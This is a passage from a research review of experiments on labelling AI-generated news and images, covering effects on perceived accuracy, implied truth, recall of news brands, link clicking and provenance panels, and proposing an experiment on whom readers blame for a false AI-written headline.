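The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about basic income. It did not measurably change their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation in online news.

Toff and Simon may have missed a small drop in perceived accuracy because they had fewer than half as many participants and used a four-point scale. The studies also used different articles and labels. The table compares the results and also gives each change as a percentage of the scale's full range.

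| Experiment | What people rated | Change with the label | Percentage of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, 2023 | Accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines | −0.21 points | 4.2% |
| Altay and Gilardi, 2024 | Accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines | −0.12 points | 2.4% |
| Toff and Simon | Trust in the outlet | −0.4 points | 4% |
| Toff and Simon | Accuracy of the article | −0.03 points | 1%, could be chance |
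| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of the article | −0.163 points | 4.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Interest in the policy | −0.096 points | 3.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Support for the policy | −0.022 points | 0.6%, could be chance |

The effect may have become smaller since then. Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article, and the label lowered that group's accuracy ratings by 0.16 points less. That implies a drop of roughly 0.08 points for people who read the explanation and 0.24 for the rest. At the time, 53% of people had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. Far more people use AI now, so a new label may surprise them less.

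### Labels that people believe and then ignore

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested political arguments instead of news. They showed 1,601 Americans messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that AI had written the message, some read that a human expert had, and others saw no label. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average.

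Gallegos and colleagues found that labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it, even though 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. The results may differ from those of the news experiments because of the kind of text. Readers can judge an argument about student athletes on its merits, but they have to rely on whoever reports that a court has issued an arrest warrant.

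### The average across many experiments

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also find small effects. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies in 2026 and found that people rated news and its source as slightly less credible when the news had an AI label than when it had a human label. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, an earlier review of 30 experiments by Wang and Huang, found a small loss of credibility but no overall effect on other evaluations of the news. The effect on those evaluations was more negative for social and political topics than for environmental ones.

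The third meta-analysis covers misinformation made with AI and draws on 33,801 participants. It found that labels reduce credibility modestly on average, but results vary widely with label design and type of content. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* summarises the meta-analysis and warns against relying on labels alone.

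Some experiments have found no significant effect. Li, Yang and Yu found no significant overall difference in credibility among 236 participants, which may be too few to detect an effect of the usual size. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, a separate experiment on true and false texts, found no significant effect on accuracy, credibility or sharing. The evidence comes largely from the United States, as Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* notes.

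Kim and colleagues found that an AI label reduced an article's credibility more when a person had written the article. Claude's watermark also flags text that the model only proofread, so a newsroom or platform that automatically turned watermarks into visible labels could put an AI label on a reporter's own article, the kind that lost the most credibility in the study.

The effect of an AI label may also depend on which other labels readers see. In an earlier American experiment that Altay and Gilardi cite, an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of human-written headlines by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw both "AI" and "human" labels. A feed that marked some headlines as AI-written and others as the publisher's own might therefore cause a larger drop in perceived accuracy than a page where every headline had the same label.

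### True stories lose belief too

Altay and Gilardi found that labels reduced belief in true and false stories by about the same amount, whereas an ideal label would make people doubt only the false ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which a total of 11,044 people judged political news posts with AI-generated images. Labelling the images made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

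Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether labels make people think harder about what is true. They showed 1,354 people in the US and EU news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, and a second saw "AI-Generated" on the AI images. For a third group, the researchers deliberately left the label off some AI images and put it on some human-made ones.

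Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labelled, slightly more than the 82.1% rejected without labels. But the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

To measure how well people told true claims from false ones, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated a score called sensitivity:

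*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of true claims that a person accepts as true, *F* is the share of false claims they accept as true, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. Someone who accepts 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones scores about 0.48.

Participants scored 0.47 on average without labels and 0.41 with them, so the labels made people slightly worse at the task. Höltervennhoff and colleagues concluded that participants had used the label as a shortcut, treating it as a sign that a claim was false. Yet 75.7% of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real social media.

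Some extra doubt about AI rewrites may be reasonable, since they add a step at which errors can occur. But a reader who becomes slightly more doubtful of every summary Apple labels will also wrongly doubt the accurate ones. Without an error rate for Apple's summaries, nobody can tell whether a drop of about 4% reflects too much doubt or too little.

### What happens to unlabelled text

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carry a warning, people believe the headlines without warnings more. Readers may assume that someone has checked every headline and marked the ones that failed. Those warnings were fact-checkers' judgements about truth, which an AI label is not, so it isn't obvious that an AI label would have the same effect.

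Labelling some AI images seems to affect whether people believe that the events shown in images really happened. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts in April 2025, six with real photographs and six with AI images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each image had really happened.

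The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in an image by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels also raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, the increase had been about a third of the decrease. Most posts in a real feed would probably have no label, so small increases in belief across them could add up to more than the decreases for the few labelled posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that unlabelled content seemed more authentic when only some AI images had labels.

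Not all of this increase is harmful. In the German experiment it was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to tell whether the two increases really differ. If they do, people mainly became more confident in real photographs, which deserved it.

The evidence for headlines is less clear. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments, although in the second they told participants that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled. In that experiment, they estimated an increase of 0.04 points on the six-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.11. They therefore could not rule out an increase as large as the one in Germany, which would be about 0.10 points.

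With AI rewrites, this effect may matter more for authorship than for belief. Article 50 does not require a visible label on much AI text, including summaries that an editor has checked. If Google labelled its headlines in Discover but not rewritten titles in Search, readers who had learned to look for the label might assume the publisher wrote an unlabelled title. None of these experiments tested that, because they measured whether participants believed the unlabelled items, not who participants thought had written them.

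### Belief, authorship and blame

The questions in these experiments mostly concern whether something is true or an outlet can be trusted.

| Experiment | Name shown with the content | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | None | Is the claim in the headline accurate? |
| Toff and Simon | An invented outlet | Is the organisation that published the article trustworthy? |
| Wang and colleagues | A page laid out like BBC News | Is the information accurate? |
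| Pawelczyk and colleagues | An account name, blurred | Did the event really happen? |

It is reasonable to leave out publishers' names, because people already have opinions about PCMag or the BBC that could hide a small effect of the label. But the name makes an AI rewrite look like the publisher's words, so an experiment without one cannot show whether a label corrects that impression.

A label can convince readers that AI wrote a text without changing how much they believe it, so answers about belief are also a poor guide to what readers think about authorship. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments in which labels on political images made people think humans had been less involved in making them, whether or not AI had made the images. The labels did not change how true people thought the images were, or whether they would engage with them. Participants in Gallegos and colleagues'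 experiment similarly believed the label about who wrote the text, and the text still persuaded them.

Conversely, a label could reduce belief in Google's drone headline because readers suspect PCMag of using AI. In a study that measured only belief, the label would seem to have worked, even though readers blamed the wrong company. A question about human involvement would not reveal this mistake either, because it does not cover whose AI produced the text.

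Ten newsrooms in the US, Brazil and Switzerland added notes about their use of AI to real stories for research by Toff and Trusting News, which helps journalists earn their audiences' trust (*How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*). In surveys, most people said they trusted the story less after seeing the note. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* adds that tests comparing different versions of a story gave more nuanced results. This is a reason to treat the survey result with caution, since people may overestimate how much a label affects them. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62.3% expected the label to make headlines seem less true, yet the average drop was small.

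The newsrooms in that research were disclosing their own use of AI, so the publisher named on the story was also responsible for the AI text. Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the two roles by putting a label that named ChatGPT on a page that looked like the BBC's. A reader could have understood the label to mean that a BBC journalist had used ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT had written the report without the BBC's involvement. The researchers asked participants about the article's accuracy, but not which of these they believed or whom they would have blamed for a mistake.

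## Experiments on the form of disclosure and what readers attribute to whom

A reader who learns that a headline was false can blame the publisher only if they remember whose name was beside it. Many people forget the name within a day or two, even if they opened the article.

### How often readers remember the news brand

Kalogeropoulos and Newman (2017), in *‘I Saw the News on Facebook’*, tracked the desktop browsing of British adults who had agreed to share it. Between 10 and 48 hours after someone viewed a news story, the researchers showed them its headline in a survey and asked which website they had read it on. 1,609 people completed 3,128 surveys. The table shows how often they chose the right website.

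| How the reader reached the story | All readers | Readers for whom the site was their main online news source |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, from another page on the site | 81% | 92% |
| Through social media | 47% | 80% |
| Through a search engine | 37% | 72% |

People remembered how they had reached a story better than which brand had published it. After visits from search, 57% correctly said they had used a search engine. Most people who could not name the right brand said they did not remember, and the next most common answer was the BBC. A famous publisher may therefore get some of the credit or blame for other publishers' stories.

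Recall also varied by publisher. After a search, 61% of the BBC's readers named it correctly, compared with 19% for the Mirror and the Independent. Kalogeropoulos and Newman attribute much of the variation to loyalty. Guessing may also explain some of it, since someone who mainly reads the BBC and guesses "BBC" will often be right.

Kalogeropoulos later analysed the same data with Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen in *News Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments*. The advantage of direct visits remained after they allowed for differences in age and news habits. In *Do people know where they get their news from?*, Nielsen (2018) adds that people who spent longer reading an article were more likely to remember who produced it.

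These figures are nine years old and cover only people who clicked through to a news site. Someone who scrolls past a false headline in Discover sees it for a second or two and never sees the publisher's page, so they are probably less likely to remember the publisher's name. If so, most readers of a false AI headline will not blame any particular publisher for long, but the loyal readers who do remember are the ones whose loss would hurt the publisher most.

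### Wording

Altay and Gilardi's experiment, in which an unexplained "AI-generated" label lowered belief but milder definitions of it did not, shows that wording can matter. Other researchers have changed what the label says about the content or about the reason for using AI. *Unspectacular Feed* reviews two such experiments, both on images:

- Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about how someone made a post with labels warning that it could mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the label about AI alone had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with them.
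- Li and Lu found that people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had wanted to save money. They still trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs.

A publisher can explain its own use of AI in this way, but not a headline that Google's system wrote, because the publisher never decided to use that system.

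Even a carefully worded disclosure can confuse people. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested the notice "An AI-tool was used to add an extra layer to the editing process", adapted from notices that news organisations had begun to use. One participant doubted that their own mother would know what the notice meant.

None of these experiments tested "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" or a similar phrase, so they cannot show whether readers would think the BBC had used Apple's software.

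### One line or a full explanation

Prajod and colleagues mainly wanted to know how detailed a notice should be. They had ChatGPT rewrite articles from news organisations such as the BBC and CNN, and presented the results as the work of invented news outlets. All 40 participants first read four articles without a notice. They then read eight more, with a one-line notice for one group and a detailed notice for the other. The detailed notice listed what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

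The researchers measured trust with three questions about fairness, bias and accuracy, worth up to 15 points. They measured checking by letting participants spend a token after each article to see the headline and logo of the news organisation whose article the AI had used. Participants believed they had a limited number of tokens. After each set of four articles, participants said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

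| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust clearly fell only for lifestyle articles, from an average of 9.9 with no notice to 9.2 with a detailed one. The overall fall in the subscription rate could have been due to chance, but the fall to 22% for articles largely written by AI was statistically significant. One-line notices did little to reduce trust in the outlet, and readers shown either kind of notice checked sources more often than those shown none.

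People may check more for reasons other than suspicion. In interviews, 22 people said they had spent a token because the topic interested them, and 19 mentioned trust. A few had only wanted to see how the tokens worked. Everyone also read the articles without a notice first, so some of the change may have come from practice or tiredness.

The detailed notice changed several things at once, so readers might have lost trust because it was longer, because it described the AI's work more fully, or because its invitation to report errors made errors seem likely. For AI rewrites, the contact address is the most interesting part because it shows readers whom to hold responsible. Participants liked the address, and 22 preferred the detailed notice even though it lowered trust. Of the 11 who preferred the one-line notice, eight suggested a short notice with more detail available on request.

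The experiment was small. Judging from its percentages, only 16 people saw the one-line notices and 18 the detailed ones, after the researchers excluded six of the 40 participants for saying in interviews that they had not noticed or read at least one notice. Those six missed a notice even though the notices were at the top of the article and the researchers had told everyone to read them first, so many more people will miss one on a phone.

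### Credit to people and sources

A notice can also name the sources of a text. In Toff and Simon's experiment, the label reduced trust in the outlet, and a list of the AI's sources offset most of that loss, but the outlet had chosen to use AI. On a headline that Google's system wrote, a list of sources might instead strengthen the impression that the listed publishers stand behind it.

*Unspectacular Feed* tests a much fuller kind of credit for pictures on social media. LeeYouk and Karahalios built a feed in which people who post an image can name the original picture, describe what they asked the AI to do and why, and mark the parts it changed. Viewers can inspect these records and the poster's history of disclosures, and can blur the AI-made parts.

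The idea came partly from interviews in which image makers called simple AI labels unfair to them. One used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout but did not disclose it, because viewers might assume that AI had made the whole post. Altay and Gilardi's participants made a similar assumption about labelled headlines.

LeeYouk and Karahalios then tested the feed with 15 people who posted images about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 who viewed such posts. Viewers used the disclosures and histories to judge who was trustworthy, but they did not always trust a picture when they thought well of its disclosure. This is sensible, since someone can honestly describe how they made a misleading image. The sample is too small to show how common this reaction is, and no participant judged a rewritten text.

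### Before the text, after it or behind a tap

Wang and colleagues put their disclosure label at the end of an article and still found lower belief, while Prajod and colleagues put theirs at the top and found that a one-line label had little effect. The two studies also used different labels, articles and participants, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how a label's position affects readers.

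On social media, the position of a notice depends on the platform. *Media Integrity and Authentication* shows how five platforms displayed the same AI image, posted with Content Credentials attached, in February 2026. LinkedIn displayed an icon automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the person posting the image switched it on. On all five, viewers had to tap or click to see the details.

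Platforms may also fail to label content that carries a signal of AI generation. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit in which Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content with standard signals of this kind to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labeled only 61% of the uploads.

Evidence from search suggests that people pay most attention to what comes first. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Hiding an overview at the top of the page raised clicks to outside websites from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. Google decides where each overview goes, so differences between the searches may explain part of the contrast.

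More than 95% of the participants, including those who had lost their AI Overviews, said afterwards that they had noticed no change to the search page or were unsure. A label a few words long would need to be very prominent to reach people who overlook the disappearance of whole paragraphs, although an absence is easier to miss than a visible label.

### Separating quotation from paraphrase

An interface could show a publisher's exact words in one typeface and the model's words in another. Readers would then see where The Verge's headline ends and Google's wording begins, which a label on the whole card cannot show. None of the experiments described here tested this design.

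Guan's related method ties every sentence of a summary to exact quotations, but the people who tested it were not asked whom they thought they were reading. Quotation marks could also mislead readers if the model supplied the quotation, since assistants sometimes altered quotations in the BBC's first audit. The software would therefore have to copy the quoted words directly from the page.

### Links and how often people open them

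A link lets readers discover that a publisher did not write or report something. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025, which included 68,879 Google searches. People clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

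The 1% may be slightly too low. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same figure, explains that a click counted only if it led to one of the first three sources. Pew also identified the links by rerunning the searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the vast majority of visits would still end without the reader opening a source.

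Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle, so Pew's comparison between pages with and without them does not prove that summaries reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen avoided that problem by using random assignment. People made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search that triggered an overview when they saw it and 0.61 when the extension hid it, a reduction of about 38%. A later account, the Indian School of Business's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, gives the reduction as 39.8%. People whose overviews were hidden were no less satisfied with their searches.

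The available figures for chatbots are self-reported. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of people in 27 countries and territories say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. These percentages are calculated from a group that includes people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% use them for news, so the 4% implies that a little under half of those users say they regularly click through. That would be a high rate, and people may well overestimate how often they check.

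Chatbot users who click a link are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. Still, their most common reason is to get more detail (51%). A link can therefore help people who already have doubts, but a reader who finds a false claim plausible has little reason to open it.

Links also affect people who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers collected from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and inflation. Some participants saw answers with links to sources, and others saw the same answers without links. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links increased both about as much as valid ones did. Participants clicked more when they had links, but evidently didn't check them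 carefully enough to tell which were valid.

The name on the link probably adds to this trust. The researcher Hagar told the Columbia Journalism Review that people in a study of AI use described trust as a "transitive property", passing from CNN to the AI that cited it. They often scanned the outlets' names without opening the links.

In the survey of 1,000 people in the UK that Reeves describes, more than 90% trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the source it cited, compared with around 25% if they felt neutral about the source. The survey was done for a publishers' trade body, and it shows a correlation, which may partly reflect people who trust most things they read. Nearly half of those who trust a source will click at least one link, but 32% of those who trust it completely are willing to stop at the AI's answer. Readers may therefore fail to check a false answer because they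 trust the newspaper it cites.

### Panels that show the evidence

A provenance panel puts some of that evidence on the page, so readers don't have to open the links. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a panel that appears beside a text, names the sources and shows how many of the text's claims have support, such as "5/5 Claims Verified".

Eighty-one people each read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some texts were true, while others contained convincing inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Each person saw one text with no notice, one with a banner saying AI had made it, and one with the panel. They rated how factual each text was, from 0 to 10.

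| Display | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50, could be chance |
| AI banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Provenance panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

The panel helped people much more than the banner did, but it was always right. The researchers gave true texts full marks and false texts none, instead of using the score their software would have calculated. The experiment therefore shows that people believe such a panel, and they might believe a wrong one just as readily.

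The topics also differed between conditions. The only true text shown without a notice was about quantum computing, while the true texts shown with a banner were about silk and matcha. This may explain why the banner seems to have raised belief in true texts, whereas labels in other experiments have usually lowered it.

The software's real score is much less reliable. It first splits a text into factual claims and searches the web for each one. Every source gets a weight of up to 1, depending on its reputation and how well it matches the claim. The score is:

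*D* = (1 − *P*) × tanh(*S* ÷ 5)

To get *S*, the software adds up the weights of the sources for each claim, raises each total to the power of 1.2, and adds the results for all the claims. It then applies the function tanh to *S* ÷ 5, which gives a number between 0 and 1. To measure inconsistency, the model answers the same question five times, and *P* is the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other.

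The formula would misjudge many news headlines. A headline with one claim and no inconsistency would score at most 0.20 if only one newspaper had the story, but a false one could reach 0.63 if three trusted sites repeated the claim. PCMag had warned that other outlets' headlines gave a false impression of the US drone rules, so a panel like this might have shown Google's false headline as better supported than PCMag's correction.

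Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested the score on 200 answers from a model. The full score ranked a true answer above a false one 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The consistency check alone did better, at about 60%.

People may also rely on a panel less than they say they want to. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a panel that shows the claims in an AI answer beside evidence from research papers. Participants recognised that they needed to verify the answers, but their trust did not reflect this. One said the time limit had changed how they used and trusted the AI's output.

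Even an accurate panel would not tell readers who chose the words.

### Whom readers blame for an actual error

No published experiment appears to have shown people a false AI summary beside a publisher's name and then measured whom they blamed. The BBC and Ipsos survey asked about errors in general, and the closest experiments on blame did not include a publisher.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a case in which someone checks current events with an AI system, gets inaccurate news and posts about it. Participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, but a news organisation is not among the options. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors judge the AI's user, the victim, and the AI system together with its deployer. Both designs make people divide all the responsibility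 among the listed parties, so neither could show how much would fall on the BBC.

*Signals of Provenance* (2025) interviewed sighted and blind people about who should be responsible for labelling AI content. Some thought platforms should take the lead, and others wanted platforms and creators to share the duty. Google would be both the platform and the creator for a Discover headline, since it runs the feed and its system wrote the words. But a person who thinks Google should have labelled a headline may still blame the newspaper for a mistake in it.

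The table shows what these studies measured for each design. An empty cell means that none of them measured that outcome, although other studies may have.

| Design | Noticing | Recall of the source | Belief or trust | Checking | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI notice | | 81% direct, 47% social media, 37% search | | | |
| Wording | | | Unexplained "AI-generated" lowers belief; milder definitions do not | | |
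| Amount of detail | 6 of 40 missed or skipped a notice | | Detailed notices lower trust in lifestyle articles | 0.31 tokens with no notice, 0.42 with one line, 0.46 with detail | |
| Credit to people and sources | | | List of sources largely offsets lost trust in the outlet | | |
| Position of the notice | | | | | |
| Quotation separate from paraphrase | | | | | |
| Links | | | Trust rises, even with invalid links | Clicks on 1% of visits | |
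| Provenance panel | | | True and false texts 4.15 points apart, against 1.66 with a banner | | |

### A test with one false headline

A single experiment could begin to fill the column on blame. Researchers would show people a news feed containing the headline "Council saves Mill Lane library from closure", beside the name of a newspaper whose article says the council has only postponed the closure. Everyone would see the same headline and newspaper, with one of three notices chosen at random:

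- "AI generated"
- "Headline written by Google's AI"
- "Headline written by Google's AI. The newspaper has not checked it."

The EU's icon gives readers no more information than the label "AI generated". Adding Google's name identifies the author in Goffman's sense, the party that chose the words. From the last notice, readers also learn that the newspaper is not the principal, the party whose position the words express.

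After people scrolled through the feed, the researchers would ask who wrote the headline, with options including a journalist at the newspaper, the newspaper using AI, Google's AI, and "don't know". They would reveal the mistake and show the newspaper's own headline only after people had answered. They would ask separately whether the newspaper, Google and the reader were each at fault, so that people could blame more than one of them. A real newspaper that agreed to take part would be better than an invented one, because its regular readers may react differently from people who don't know it.

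The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose 35% would blame the newspaper under "AI generated", the same share as held the news source responsible in the BBC and Ipsos survey, and that naming Google would lower this to 25%. The number needed in each group is:

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.35 and *p*₂ is 0.25. *a* sets the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. Three notices allow three comparisons, so each comparison gets a third of the usual 5% risk, which makes *a* 2.394. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, *b* is 1.282. The result is 561 people per group, or 1,683 in all.

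Prajod and colleagues calculated that 36 people would be enough for their experiment, partly because they could measure each person several times. Researchers testing blame can measure each person only once, because anyone who has just learned that one headline was false will be suspicious of the next.

The calculation also assumes that everyone reads the notice. If 15% miss it, as in Prajod and colleagues' experiment, and the notices have no effect on those people, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5 and each group needs 790 people. If half miss it, each group needs 2,365. The researchers should keep people who miss the notice in the main analysis, because a notice that readers overlook does little for the newspaper.

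A second survey a day or two later could ask which newspaper's name was beside the headline. Some people may have forgotten by then, and others may remember the newspaper and the mistake but not that Google's AI wrote the headline.
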